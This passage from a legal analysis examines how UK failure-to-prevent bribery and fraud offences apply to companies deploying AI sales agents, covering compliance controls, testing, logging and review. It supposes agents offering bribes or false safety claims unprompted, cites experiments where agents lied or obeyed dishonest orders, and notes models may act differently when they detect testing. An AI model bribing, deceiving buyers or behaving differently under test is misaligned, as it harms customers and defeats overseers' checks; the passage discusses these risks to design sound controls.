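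These cases do not show that the defence can never succeed, because the cases that become public are likely to be those with the weakest procedures. A company with a good defence has less reason to settle, and the SFO considers the likely strength of the defence before deciding whether it has enough evidence to charge. Settlement terms are also negotiated. A company may accept that its procedures were inadequate because a trial could cost it more, even if a jury might have found them adequate.

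### "Adequate" and "reasonable"

Parliament used "reasonable" instead of "adequate" in the later offences of failing to prevent tax evasion and fraud, which raised the worry that "adequate" is a stricter standard. In ordinary speech, procedures that failed to stop a bribe may have been reasonable, but people might hesitate to call them adequate.

In its review of the Act, published in March 2019, a House of Lords committee concluded that "adequate" does not require more than what is reasonable in all the circumstances, and wanted the Ministry's guidance to make this clear. Ashfords' *Anti-bribery Procedures* (2019) reports that the government refused.

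The committee's reading is probably right, because under the stricter one the defence would almost never succeed. But a committee's view of an Act that Parliament passed nine years earlier does not bind a judge. The difference in wording also still matters in one way, because a company accused of failing to prevent fraud can argue that it was reasonable to have no procedures at all. Section 7 has no such wording, so Skansen had to make a similar argument without it.

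The committee otherwise praised the Act, but it found the guidance less helpful to small and medium-sized firms, according to the National Law Review's *House of Lords Bribery Act 2010 Committee Publishes Post-Legislative Scrutiny*. In the Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the House of Lords Select Committee* (2019), the government said it had not expected such firms to be the main focus of enforcement. Yet the only company to have tested the defence before a jury had about 30 staff.

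### What the Serious Fraud Office examines

On 26 November 2025, the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) replaced its 2020 guidance for investigators and prosecutors who assess a company's compliance programme. The new *SFO Guidance on Evaluating a Corporate Compliance Programme* lists six purposes for such an assessment. Two concern the defences to failing to prevent bribery and fraud. The other four are deciding whether to prosecute, whether to consider a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), what compliance terms to put in a DPA, and how compliance should affect the sentence.

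A company's compliance programme is judged at different dates for different purposes. For the section 7 defence, only the procedures in place at the time of the bribe count. The SFO also looks at the programme at the time of charge when it decides whether a prosecution is in the public interest. For a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), it considers the programme at the time of the offence, when the company reported the offence, and when the agreement is made. Ultra's new owners replaced its management and compliance team, which could therefore improve its chances of a settlement but could not give it a defence.

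The SFO regards written policies as only a starting point. It examines how they affect "conduct on the ground", and can compel people to produce documents and answer questions. It accepts that isolated failures do not necessarily make procedures inadequate, but asks whether the company had enough protection against people bypassing its controls. It gives the example of an approval process backed by periodic audits to check that staff obtain the approvals. Ultra had an approval process but applied it inconsistently.

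No score or checklist guarantees a favourable assessment. Mondaq's *New UK SFO guidance on evaluating corporate compliance programmes* calls the SFO's guidance a missed opportunity because it lacks specific and measurable indicators. The complaint is fair, although a fixed list would encourage companies to comply only on paper, which the SFO wants to avoid.

The SFO's guidance does not mention AI, although companies were already using AI agents when it was published. But it refers readers with a US connection to the US Department of Justice's guidance, which has included questions about managing AI risks since September 2024. Anyone applying the established principles to a company's AI agent therefore still has to argue by analogy.

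### United Insurance Brokers

A second jury may consider the defence. In April 2025 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged United Insurance Brokers Limited (UIBL), a London reinsurance broker, with failing to prevent bribery in Ecuador between 2013 and 2016. The SFO alleges that UIBL's US-based intermediaries paid state officials in return for reinsurance contracts worth $38 million. Clifford Chance's *Prosecution for failure to prevent bribery may bring further clarity* (2025) puts the alleged bribes at about $3 million. The SFO's *UK insurance broker charged with failure to prevent bribery* notes that a contested trial would be its first section 7 case before a jury.

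UIBL has emphasised that the allegations concern outside intermediaries and that none of its current or former employees face charges, according to Insurance Business' *UIBL faces SFO corporate bribery case over Ecuador contracts*. UIBL could still be convicted, because an intermediary can be an associated person. The role of intermediaries also makes the case a better test than Skansen of how closely a company must supervise people outside its staff.

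The Serious Fraud Office's *United Insurance Brokers Limited* (2025) records that magistrates sent the company to Southwark Crown Court for a hearing on 4 June 2025. There appears to be no public report of a trial date or verdict since then, or of any other contested section 7 trial in 2025 or 2026.

A trial may not produce a result. The SFO's prosecution over London Mining, another corruption case, collapsed in 2026 after the agency admitted that its old software had missed almost 600,000 items of evidence. Solicitors Journal's *Can the SFO restore its credibility?* (2026) asks whether DPAs are becoming the agency's most reliable way to deal with large companies. If UIBL goes to trial, the jury will again give no reasons, but the judge will have to tell the jurors what "adequate" means. If convicted, UIBL could ask the Court of Appeal to decide whether the judge was right.

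## What procedures would be adequate for a deployed AI agent?

The defence in section 7(2) requires "adequate procedures designed to prevent persons associated with C" from bribing, where C is the company. If an AI agent is not a person, a spending limit on the agent may not count as such a procedure. A prosecutor could argue that the limit restrains software, and that only procedures that restrain people can support the defence.

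Limits on an AI agent would probably count as procedures to prevent bribery by associated persons, even though they apply to the agent. The jury considers the adequate procedures defence only once the prosecution has proved that an associated person committed bribery. If that person was an exporter's sales director who told the agent to offer a £4,000 bribe, a limit on what the agent could offer also limited what he could do through it.

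It may be harder to show that the procedures were "designed" to prevent bribery. Companies often restrict their software to avoid mistakes, data leaks or overspending, and a jury may doubt that such restrictions had anything to do with bribery. The exporter does not have to show that preventing bribery was the only reason for a control, but a dated document listing it among the reasons would help.

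### Misuse by staff and unprompted offers

An employee may use the agent to pay a bribe, or the agent may offer one without being told to. Some controls help against only one of these. Requiring two people to approve any change to the agent's instructions makes it harder for a sales director to add an order to pay a buyer, but it doesn't stop the agent from offering a bribe on its own. Testing how the agent handles a greedy buyer can show whether it would do that, but the director can still rewrite the instructions after the tests. A payment system that blocks payments to customers' employees helps in both situations.

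Section 7 gives the exporter a direct reason to guard against misuse of the agent, but only an indirect one to guard against the agent's unprompted offers. If the agent offers a bribe unprompted and no human is guilty of bribery, the exporter needs no defence. But a sales director may notice the offers and let them continue, or a finance manager may knowingly approve a payment, and a jury may then have to consider the exporter's procedures. Controls that stop the agent from making offers therefore also help to prevent bribery by "persons", because employees have no offers to tolerate or pay.

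### The US Justice Department's questions

No UK authority appears to have explained what adequate procedures for an AI agent would look like. The US Department of Justice came closer in September 2024, when it added questions about AI to its *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which its prosecutors use to decide whether to charge a company and on what terms to settle. According to Porzio, Bromberg & Newman's *Emerging Technologies, Investigations And Acquisitions Are The Focus For Department Of Justice* (2024), the department's definition of AI includes autonomous systems that work without human oversight, so it would cover the exporter's agent.

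National Law Review's *Building an AI Governance Program That Satisfies Both DOJ and SEC Compliance* lists questions that prosecutors should ask. These include how the company reduces "deliberate or reckless misuse" of technology, including by insiders, and how it curbs unintended consequences. Prosecutors should also ask whether controls keep the technology to its intended purposes, what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess its AI, and how it enforces accountability.

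On 3 December 2026 Attorney General Todd Blanche supplemented these questions with a memo. It calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's official term since September, but Robinson (2026) points out in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* that the definition covers many ordinary business tools. Under the memo, unexpected behaviour by an AI system does not in itself create criminal liability, and a company cannot escape liability by giving a task to an AI system. Prosecutors may find a company's controls deficient, but under most statutes that does not prove a guilty mind. English bribery law leads to much the same results.

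In the United States, a good compliance programme can persuade prosecutors to be lenient, but it is not generally a defence at trial. Section 7(2), by contrast, provides a full defence, which the company must prove, so a gap in its evidence can do more direct harm in an English court. The memo imposes no new duties, even on American companies, but its questions are still a useful starting point for a British prosecutor who has to examine the exporter's deployment from beginning to end.

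### Tasks, countries and customers

A prosecutor would want to know whether anyone at the exporter had considered bribery before switching on the agent. A general AI policy may not show this. Spencer West's *Corporate AI Governance*, a law firm's marketing brochure, sensibly recommends an inventory of AI systems and a risk assessment before each deployment. Its cover refers to the offence of failing to prevent bribery, but its list of risks to assess, which includes data protection, bias and intellectual property, omits bribery. So do its examples of incidents that staff should escalate. A company that used the brochure as a template could document its AI agent in detail without assessing the risk of corrupt payments.

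The exporter should assess the bribery risk of each of the agent's tasks separately. An agent that writes product descriptions has little opportunity to bribe anyone. An agent that negotiates can promise a bribe, and one with access to money can also pay it. The country and the customer matter for the same reasons as with human staff. For example, the purchasing manager of a state hospital may be a foreign public official, in which case prosecutors could rely on section 6.

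An AI agent told to find prospects may also write to a ministry in a country where the exporter has never traded, without anyone having decided to sell there. A company normally has to decide to send human salespeople to a new country, which gives its compliance staff a chance to object. The exporter could list the countries and types of customer that the agent may approach, and block the rest until someone has assessed them. Ultra rated some countries wrongly, whereas an exporter without such a list may never have rated the countries its agent approaches.

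### Spending and payees

The engineer gave the agent £5,000 to spend on each deal to save time on approvals. A prosecutor would ask what the agent legitimately needed to buy. If it needed only product samples and courier services, the exporter could have let it pay only a few approved suppliers. A limit on the amount is a poor substitute, because the £4,000 bribe falls within it and the agent or the sales director could split a larger bribe into several payments.

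Someone who has no stake in the sale should approve any other payment. If the sales director approves payments, the control is useless against him. Approval may also be ineffective if it relies on documents the agent wrote. Nicole Argentieri, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, gave "false approvals and documentation generated by AI" as an example of the new risks, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks*. The exporter's agent could easily produce a consulting agreement, an invoice and a summary of advice that the purchasing manager never gave. The approver should therefore have to confirm from another source that the service is real.

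The exporter could also compare each payee with the names of people who work for its customers. This would catch the £4,000 if it went to the purchasing manager's own account, but not if it went to her brother's company. BSI, the UK's national standards body, suggests automated checks for unexpected payments, duplicate invoices and round-number transactions. A £4,000 fee to a new payee just before a customer awards a contract should trigger such a check, but many honest payments would too.

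None of this would stop a bribe that doesn't go through the payment system. The agent could, for example, promise the purchasing manager's son an internship.

### Twenty offers a year

Suppose the exporter's agent conducts 200,000 negotiations a year and makes an improper offer of money in one in 10,000, or 20 a year. If all 20 lead to an attempted payment and a payment check catches 95% of them, one bribe a year gets through. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real rate for any sales agent.

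The check stops payments but does not stop the agent from offering bribes. A defence lawyer would surely tell the jury that only one bribe was paid in 200,000 negotiations, but the agent still sent 20 corrupt offers. Any of these could be a crime if a human with a guilty mind is responsible for it.

An earlier control would reduce both figures. If a filter on outgoing emails caught 90% of the improper offers, two would reach buyers. The payment check would then let through an average of one bribe every ten years. This assumes the two checks fail independently, which may be too optimistic, because an innocent-looking phrase such as "consulting fee" could get past both.

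The 95% figure also depends on the bribes used to measure it. A check might catch every payment to a customer's employee and miss every payment to a relative's company. If 95% of the test bribes went to employees, the check would score 95%, but it would catch nothing from an agent that always paid relatives' companies. The sales director may also know what the check looks for and choose a payee it would miss.

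False alarms are another drawback. If there is one payment for each negotiation and the check wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, it would flag about 2,000 honest payments a year alongside 19 bribes. An employee who reviews more than a hundred honest payments for every bribe may well start approving every flagged payment.

Even a reliable figure for how often the agent offers bribes unprompted would not settle whether the exporter's procedures were adequate, because the Act sets no acceptable number of bribes. If the sales director ordered the bribe, the jury would ask what the exporter did to stop him, and the figure would hardly matter.

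The calculation matters most if a manager saw the figure of 20 and left the agent running. A prosecutor could fairly ask what the exporter did with the result, even though it would be perverse to treat the exporter worse than a competitor that never measured the risk.

### Instructions and sales targets

Many deployers will include an instruction such as "comply with all applicable laws" in the agent's prompt. Under the US memo, an instruction to "follow the law" does not by itself show that a compliance programme is effective, and neither do technical permissions. Such instructions are still worth having, since one sentence forbidding fraud stopped the sham coffee trades in *CoffeeBench*. But Vedanta and Kumaraguru found that light safeguards did not reliably prevent severe failures in simulated governments, and they recommend "enforceable rules" for AI agents with real authority. A deployer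 can enforce an instruction not to pay customers' employees by also having the payment system block those transfers.

A specific instruction is more useful than a general one. The exporter could tell the agent never to offer money, gifts, jobs or favours to anyone who works for a customer, and to stop and alert a named person if someone asks for them. The second part matters because the purchasing manager may raise the subject herself. If she writes that the deal would go faster with "some help for my family", a ban on offering bribes gives the agent little guidance.

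A prosecutor would compare the ban on bribes with the sales target. An agent that is told not to pay bribes but threatened with replacement if it misses the sales target has conflicting instructions, like a salesman told to follow the rules and meet his target regardless. The exporter should record who set the target and whether anyone considered how the agent might try to reach it. It should also prevent the sales director from removing the ban without someone else's approval.

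### Testing, and testing again

WilmerHale, writing about fraud, recommends testing controls against realistic failures at deployment and afterwards. For bribery, the exporter could test how its agent responds to a buyer who hints at a personal fee, an official who demands one, and a sales target it is about to miss. It should also have a tester play a dishonest sales director, since an agent that never offers a bribe unprompted may still offer one if a director asks it to.

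The number of tests limits what they can prove. If the agent behaves properly in all of 300 independent simulated negotiations, the exporter can be 95% confident only that the true rate of bribery in such negotiations is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean negotiations. (The rule of thumb is to divide three by the rate.) Fifty clean tests therefore show very little about rare events. Software can run 30,000 negotiations, but the result would apply only to situations like the simulated ones, and models may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

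The results may also go out of date if the exporter or its vendor replaces the underlying AI model, because the new one may respond differently to the same instructions. WilmerHale recommends a review for any material change to a model or its use. The exporter should repeat at least its bribery tests before it deploys a new model, and it should be able to return to the old model if the new one fails.

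Outsiders may find problems that the system's builders missed. In the Department of Justice (2026) press release on the memo, Stephen Weiss, co-chair of the Department's AI task force, urges companies to "welcome independent testing", limit agents' authority, and monitor their effects in real time.

### Logs

Under the US memo, prosecutors should ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its AI system did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around it. Robinson adds that the memo's suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies. To account for the £4,000 offer, the exporter would need the emails, the payment records, the version of the instructions in force that day, the model the agent was using, and the name of anyone who approved the payment or changed a setting.

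Some companies choose "zero data retention", under which the model's provider does not store the model's inputs or outputs, with some exceptions. The memo gives this as an example of a choice that prosecutors should test for reasonableness. A company can have good reasons for it, such as protecting customers' confidential information. The exporter could still keep its own copy under tighter control, and a prosecutor would probably ask why it did not.

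No general rule in the UK requires a company to keep an AI sales agent's logs for a set period. The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to keep logs for at least six months, but *When the agent becomes a witness* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the Act's logging duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and a sales agent usually would not be one. Six months would also be short for a bribery case, since Skansen's trial took place about five years after its bribes.

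A complete log does not prevent bribery if nobody reads it. It may even hurt the exporter if it contains months of "consulting fees" that any reader would have noticed.

### Human review

Suppose the exporter responds by having one employee read every negotiation. With 200,000 negotiations a year and 250 working days, she has to read 800 a day, which leaves 36 seconds for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. At that speed, her review could hardly be more than a formality. WilmerHale warns that checking AI-written text can become "a passive formality" because employees receive something that already looks complete and credible.

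A small random sample is not much better for finding rare bribes. If 20 of the 200,000 negotiations contain an improper offer and she reads 1% of them, she has only about an 18% chance of seeing any. She would do better to read every negotiation that involves a payment to an individual, a new consultant or a government official, plus a random sample in case those categories miss something. She should read high-risk messages before the agent sends them, because an offer can be a crime even if the exporter later withdraws it.

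A prosecutor would ask how often reviewers reject anything. If a reviewer has approved 10,000 messages in a row, the messages may all have been acceptable, or she may have stopped reading them. The exporter could test this by occasionally inserting a fake corrupt offer and recording whether she spots it. WilmerHale also recommends training for the senior managers who approve AI-written material. This training need not be very technical. For bribery, showing managers what a disguised payment looks like would be more useful than explaining how a language model works.

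### Escalation

The reviewer who spots the £4,000 offer should know that she can stop the payment and switch off the agent without asking the sales director, who may be the person responsible. Someone outside the sales team should then investigate and check whether the agent has made similar offers to other customers.

This stage fits the words of section 7(2) best because the exporter is now trying to stop a person from committing bribery. A rule requiring a finance manager to freeze a suspicious payment and call a lawyer can prevent her from committing bribery by approving it.

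Under the US memo, early discovery counts in the company's favour. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the memo as stating that prosecutors may credit a programme "even if it fails to prevent misconduct". Detection that leads to prompt correction and self-reporting can be strong evidence that the programme was working. An English jury might take a similar view if the exporter's own alarm stopped the payment. Skansen also stopped a payment, but only because a new chief executive became suspicious.

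BSI asks who will be left to blow the whistle when AI replaces employees. A junior salesman who is ordered to bribe can ring a confidential hotline. An AI agent will not report the order unless somebody has set it up to do so. The exporter could have every instruction the agent refuses sent to its compliance team. Otherwise the sales director can keep rewording a corrupt order, without anyone else knowing, until the agent accepts it.

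### Vendor contracts and audit rights

If a vendor runs the agent, the exporter may not be able to see the instructions, keep the logs or prevent a change of model. A prosecutor would ask what terms the exporter demanded before signing. WilmerHale recommends contracts that give a company enough information about a system's limitations and a right to audit its content. For a sales agent, the exporter should also ask for advance notice of model changes, access to the logs after the contract ends, and a duty to report any improper offer, including, if confidentiality allows, one that the same agent made for another customer.

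Spencer West suggests questionnaires for AI suppliers that cover security, bias and compliance with the law. The exporter would need to add questions about how the vendor earns its fee, whether the vendor's engineers can change the agent's negotiating tactics without telling customers, and whether anyone has tested the agent for offering personal benefits to buyers. A vendor that takes a percentage of each contract needs closer checks than one that charges a flat subscription, because it gains directly when a bribe wins a contract and may well be an associated person.

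An audit right that the exporter never uses is weak evidence of supervision, and so is a clause in which the vendor promises to obey the Bribery Act. Such a clause may help the exporter recover some of its losses from the vendor, but it does not help the exporter detect bribes.

### The small firm that relies on its vendor

A firm with 12 employees buys a subscription to an AI sales agent. The firm cannot run 30,000 tests, and it may have nobody who can interpret the results. If an employee uses the agent to pay a bribe, can the firm argue that it left the controls to a reputable vendor?

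What counts as adequate should depend partly on the company's size. The Ministry of Justice expects procedures to be proportionate, and under the US guidance, prosecutors should also consider a company's size instead of using a "rigid formula", as Foley's *Redline Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs March 2023 v. Sept. 2024* (2024) shows. It would be unrealistic to expect a small firm to examine an AI model that even its vendor may not fully understand. Relying on the vendor's tests could be reasonable if the firm asked for them, read them and found that they covered bribery.

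But the firm can apply some controls without technical knowledge. It can switch off the agent's access to payments or have the owner approve each payment. It can also restrict the agent to a few countries and read its emails to large customers. The vendor cannot do much about an employee who logs in with a valid password and asks for a bribe, because it does not know the customers or the staff. Standard Bank relied on a sister company to check a third party, and that did not count as an adequate procedure. A firm that relied only on its vendor's brochure would be in a worse position.

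A certificate may not be enough either. BSI recommends BS ISO 37001:2025, a standard for anti-bribery management systems, as a way to prevent and detect bribery. BSI sells standards, so it has an interest in recommending this one, though the standard may still help a firm organise its controls. A vendor's certificate suggests that the vendor manages its own bribery risks, but it does not show how the vendor's AI agent will respond to a buyer who wants a £4,000 bribe.

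In a very small firm the owner may run the agent. If she orders it to pay a bribe, prosecutors could charge the firm with bribery itself, and adequate procedures are no defence to that charge.

### Published test results

Researchers have published many experiments in which AI agents lied, colluded or followed dishonest instructions. A prosecutor could argue that a company that deployed an agent after these results appeared should have taken more care because the risk was already known.

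The Ministry of Justice expects a company to assess its risks periodically, and an assessment that ignores well-known evidence is poor. A multinational with its own AI team should know that models often comply with dishonest orders. A 12-person firm need not read academic papers, but it should take notice if its vendor sends a warning or the trade press reports that the product has offered bribes.

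The existing studies are a good reason to test agents for bribery and to limit the payments they can make, but they do not show that a particular deployment was reckless. Results published after the bribe are irrelevant to the defence.

The exporter's own tests matter much more than anyone else's. If the agent offered a bribe in a trial run and the exporter released it anyway, the jury will want to know what changed in between. The exporter has to prove that its procedures were adequate, and without tests it would have little evidence, so a lawyer who advised against testing because a bad result could end up in court would be giving poor advice.

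### A weak programme and a strong one

Suppose the exporter has a code of conduct, annual training and a whistleblowing hotline, all written for human staff. The agent's instructions require it to comply with the law. It can spend up to £5,000 on each deal and pay anyone, and the sales director can edit its instructions and approve larger payments. The vendor deletes the logs after 30 days. Nobody has considered whether the agent could pay a bribe.

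If the sales director ordered the £4,000 payment, the defence would very probably fail. The exporter has told him not to bribe, but it has given him a convenient way to do it and put him in charge of the only controls. He would not have to persuade a colleague, invent an invoice or wait for anyone's signature. The defence would be equally weak if he merely tolerated the agent's offers.

Now suppose the exporter assessed the bribery risk of each task before release and restricted the agent to approved countries. The agent can pay only listed suppliers, and the finance team independently verifies each new one. Two people from different departments must approve changes to the agent's instructions. The exporter tests the agent again whenever the model changes, and a filter holds back any email that appears to offer a personal benefit. Refused instructions and held emails go to a compliance officer,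 who can switch the agent off and has done so twice.

A determined sales director could still get a bribe through by having the agent commission "market research" from the purchasing manager's brother, whose company has a website, a bank account and a plausible report to deliver. The exporter would have a good chance of proving its defence if its finance team had called the company, checked who owned it and found nothing suspicious, but a jury could reasonably convict if the team had approved the company after a glance at documents the agent had written.

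## Does the failure-to-prevent-fraud offence offer a template?

Thirteen years after the Bribery Act, Parliament applied the same model to fraud. Under section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it commits fraud intending to benefit it or one of its clients. Reasonable procedures to prevent fraud are a defence. The offence has been in force since 1 September 2025. A few of its differences from section 7 would help with AI agents, but the main obstacle remains because a person must still commit the fraud.

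| | Section 7 (bribery) | Section 199 (fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Businesses of any size, if they are companies or partnerships | Large companies, partnerships and other incorporated bodies, with at least two of: turnover over £36 million, assets over £18 million, more than 250 employees |
| Associated person | A person who performs services for or on behalf of the organisation (presumed for employees) | An employee, agent or subsidiary, or a person who otherwise performs such services |
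| Who must be meant to benefit | The organisation, through business or a business advantage | The organisation, or a client the associated person serves on its behalf |
| Underlying offences | Bribery under section 1 or 6 | Listed offences, including fraud by false representation, false accounting and cheating the public revenue |
| Defence | Adequate procedures | Reasonable procedures, or proof that it was not reasonable to expect any |

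### The size threshold

A 12-person firm that uses an AI sales agent can commit the section 7 offence but would normally be too small to commit the section 199 offence. Nearly all other UK businesses would be too small as well. Horder (2025) notes in *Corporate criminal liability under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* that only about 8,000 of the UK's 5.5 million businesses had 250 or more employees in 2022, although they supported 39% of jobs.

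Horder objects to the threshold because, if failing to prevent fraud is wrong enough to be a crime, it is wrong for firms of every size. He thinks an exemption based on size belongs in regulation, not criminal law. He also thinks the government exempted the wrong firms, because employees are probably most likely to commit fraud for a company that is trying to grow, and many such companies are small. If Parliament wanted an exemption, he argues, it should have covered only "micro" companies, which have at most ten employees and £632,000 in turnover and are mostly run to support one person or a family.

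The government had already rejected a compromise that would have exempted only firms below about 50 employees. Kevin Hollinrake, speaking for the government in the Commons, said that larger companies have the staff and compliance departments to deal with these risks, while smaller ones are rightly focused on "driving their business forward". He did not want to burden more than 450,000 businesses unnecessarily. Horder accepts that the cost is a fair concern, and that fraud is a risk for many small traders who will never have to think about bribery.

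AI agents make the threshold harder to defend, because a firm no longer needs many employees to deal with many customers. An exporter with a turnover of £50 million, assets of £10 million and 260 employees meets two of the three conditions, so section 199 applies. If it replaces 20 salespeople with AI agents, it has 240 employees and meets only one. Unless it belongs to a larger group, it will fall outside the offence once its average headcount for the previous financial year is 240, even though it has the same customers and perhaps more capacity to mislead them.

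Hollinrake's point about cost is still partly right, since a small firm cannot test an AI agent as thoroughly as a multinational can. But section 7 already deals with this by requiring less of small firms, which seems better than exempting them. Ministers could take the same approach to fraud without a new Act, because section 201 allows them to change or remove the threshold by regulations.

The exemption also protects small firms less than it appears to, because a court can still convict a small firm of the fraud itself if one of its senior managers committed it. Good procedures are no defence to that charge. Horder complains that this treats small firms more harshly than large ones, because prosecutors may well charge large firms with failing to prevent the fraud instead.

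### Associates and clients

Section 199 makes any "agent" of the organisation an associated person, with no separate test of whether the agent performs services for it. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), the official guidance on the offence, explains that the term typically includes anyone with authority to make contracts for the organisation. Software that agrees contracts still falls outside the definition, because the subsection applies to "a person", such as an employee, agent or subsidiary, and an AI agent is not a person. It fails the test in section 8 of the Bribery Act for the same reason.

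The Home Office guidance may help some AI vendors. Under it, outside lawyers, accountants and engineers are not associated persons if they provide services *to* the organisation and not "for or on behalf of" it. A vendor that only hosts and maintains an AI agent could argue that it does the same. Section 8 of the Bribery Act also uses the phrase "for or on behalf of", so the vendor might make the same argument in a bribery case, though the guidance concerns a different Act and does not bind a court. The distinction is rather thin, since most people would say an accountant works for her clients. The argument would not protect a vendor that finds customers for the exporter in return for commission.

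The rule about clients is more useful. A large vendor might run the exporter's AI agent for a flat fee, and one of the vendor's engineers might set it to make false claims about the exporter's goods. He wants the exporter to win the contract and isn't thinking of the vendor. The vendor can still be guilty under section 199, because he meant to benefit a client he was serving on the vendor's behalf. If he had set the agent to offer bribes instead, section 7 would make the vendor liable only if he also meant to win business or a business advantage for the vendor. Parliament could sensibly copy this part of section 199 into the Bribery Act, since outside firms are likely to run many AI agents.

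Both offences depend on what a human intended. Under the Home Office guidance, a salesman who lies mainly to increase his commission can also intend to benefit his employer, because he earns nothing unless the company makes the sale. An AI agent with the goal of maximising sales has no such intention in law.

### A fraud needs a fraudster

Suppose the exporter's AI agent, instead of offering £4,000, tells the purchasing manager that a machine has passed a safety test it never took. If no employee knew or suspected that the agent would say this, nobody has committed fraud and section 199 does not apply. The Home Office states that, if the associated person has not been prosecuted, the prosecution must prove "to a criminal standard" that this person committed the underlying fraud. The exporter's prevention procedures would therefore be irrelevant, as they would be for an unforeseen bribe.

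Most of the listed offences require dishonesty. Under the test from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a court first establishes what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then asks whether ordinary decent people would consider the conduct dishonest. Software has no knowledge or belief that a court could establish at the first step. Fraud law covers lies told to machines, but only if a person tells them.

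Even so, fraud may be easier to prove than bribery when a human tolerates what the agent does. A person commits fraud by false representation if he dishonestly makes a statement that he knows "is, or might be" untrue or misleading, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. A sales director who knows that his agent invents a test result in one email out of 20 knows that any of its claims about tests might be untrue. If he knows instead that the agent will make a corrupt offer in one negotiation out of 20, that may not be enough to convict him over a particular bribe. A fraud conviction is still uncertain, because the prosecution must show that he made the statement, although the agent wrote it and he may never have seen it, and that he was dishonest and not just careless.

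A person can also commit some of the listed offences by doing nothing. Fraud can be committed by failing to disclose information one is legally required to disclose, and the Home Office notes that cheating the public revenue can include dishonest omissions. To pay a bribe under the Bribery Act, by contrast, somebody must offer, promise or give an advantage. A director who lets an AI agent send false tax returns may therefore face greater legal risk than one who lets it offer bribes.

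Section 199 could even apply to the cover-up of an unforeseen bribe. If the exporter's finance manager later discovers the £4,000 payment and dishonestly records it as a consulting fee to protect the exporter's profit on the contract, she may be guilty of false accounting, which is on the list. A large exporter would then be liable under section 199 for her false entry, though not for the bribe, unless it could show that it had reasonable procedures to prevent that fraud.

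Ministers can add offences to the list, but apart from certain money-laundering offences, any addition must be an offence of dishonesty or similar in character to specified offences already on it. A new offence that software could trigger without any human fault would be very unlikely to qualify, so Parliament would have to legislate to close the gap.

### The finance director's announcement

The law firm WilmerHale argued in May 2026 that a company's own use of AI can increase its exposure under section 199, though no court has tested this view. Employees may stop checking text that looks finished, and the firm thinks AI also makes false statements more likely in the first place. But it expects AI to make a finding of dishonesty only marginally more likely.

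Its main example is a finance director who approves an AI-written announcement of a contract that nobody has signed. The company is about to publish its half-year results, a deal is highly likely, and he wants the share price to rise. The negotiations then collapse, the company publishes a correction, and the Serious Fraud Office investigates.

The director's best defence is probably that he honestly expected the deal to go ahead, but the announcement reported a contract that he knew did not exist. He would be in much the same position if a junior colleague had written the draft, so the example does not really show that AI changes the law.

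A director who did not know the true position would be a harder case. WilmerHale would count his training in the limits of AI against him if he saw a real risk that the text was misleading and chose not to check. That is plausible if something in this particular statement rightly worried him. It is less convincing if he only remembered from a training course that AI sometimes makes things up, because almost everyone who uses it knows that. The firm also claims that people find it easier to approve a misleading AI draft than to ask for a lie directly. It bases this on experiments by Köbis and colleagues, which involved die rolls and tax reports, not company announcements.

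According to WilmerHale, investigators would ask whether the company had identified AI as a fraud risk in its outward-facing work, who approved the text, and what that person had to verify before releasing it. These questions suit a drafting tool, but an agent that sends its own emails may have no approver. A company that removes human approval might send more false statements while reducing its exposure under section 199.

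### When no procedures are reasonable

The extra defence in section 199, that it was not reasonable to expect any procedures, will probably help deployers only a little. The Home Office says it will "rarely be considered reasonable" not to have carried out even a risk assessment. A company that decides against controls for a particular risk should record the decision and who authorised it.

The fraud guidance makes it difficult for a deployer to argue that AI agents are too new for anyone to know what controls they need. It mentions AI in its suggested questions for a risk assessment, which include whether emerging technologies "open new opportunities for fraud", and again as a possible way to detect fraud. Both references are brief, and neither treats an AI system as an associated person, but they go further than the Bribery Act guidance.

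Much of the fraud guidance concerns human motives. It recommends looking for opportunity, motivation and rationalisation, with examples such as financial stress, sales targets and resentment, and suggests monitoring staff well-being. An AI agent can have an opportunity and a target, but checking it for resentment about pay will not reveal whether it is about to mislead a customer.

Horder mentions a better use for the wording of the defence, in cases where it may be reasonable for a company's procedures to be inadequate for a short time, such as just after it takes over another business. An exporter that acquires a rival and discovers an unsupervised AI agent might need a few weeks to build proper controls. But the exporter can switch off the agent in the meantime, unlike a sales team, and a jury may wonder why it didn't.

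### No prosecutions yet

No prosecution for the offence had been reported by its first anniversary, according to Travers Smith's *Crisis Management And Investigations Circular (Q3 2026)* (2026). There also appears to have been no deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) for it since. *Revised Corporate Cooperation Guidance* (Curzon and Sallybanks, 2026) reported in November that the Serious Fraud Office's only DPA since July 2021 was with Ultra Electronics and concerned bribery.

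This is unsurprising, since the offence covers only recent conduct and large fraud investigations take years. The similar offence of failing to prevent tax evasion came into force in 2017. Mayer Brown (2025) reports that the accountancy firm Bennett Verby appeared in court on that charge in August 2025, with a provisional trial date in September 2027. In *Early lessons from Ultra Electronics* (2026), Trowers & Hamlins expects the first fraud cases to end in DPAs rather than contested trials. If so, it may be some time before courts have to decide how the fraud offence applies when software makes the false statement.

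In July 2026 an independent review by the barrister Jonathan Fisher KC used section 199 as a template for a proposed offence, which would apply to online platforms that fail to prevent fraud by their users. Travers Smith explains that section 199 does not cover this fraud because the users are not associated with the platform. The new offence would keep the reasonable-procedures defence but drop the requirement that the fraudster be an associated person. Somebody would still have to commit fraud, usually a stranger using the platform. Mondaq's *Fraud In The Digital Age* (2026) describes the review's concern that human fraudsters use AI to imitate executives or invent identities. The government has said only that it is considering the recommendations.

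Prosecutors may not use section 199 much even when a human is clearly guilty. Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) argues that they will often find it easier to convict a company of a senior manager's crime, because they do not have to prove that the manager meant to benefit the company.

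## Does the senior-manager rule close the gap?

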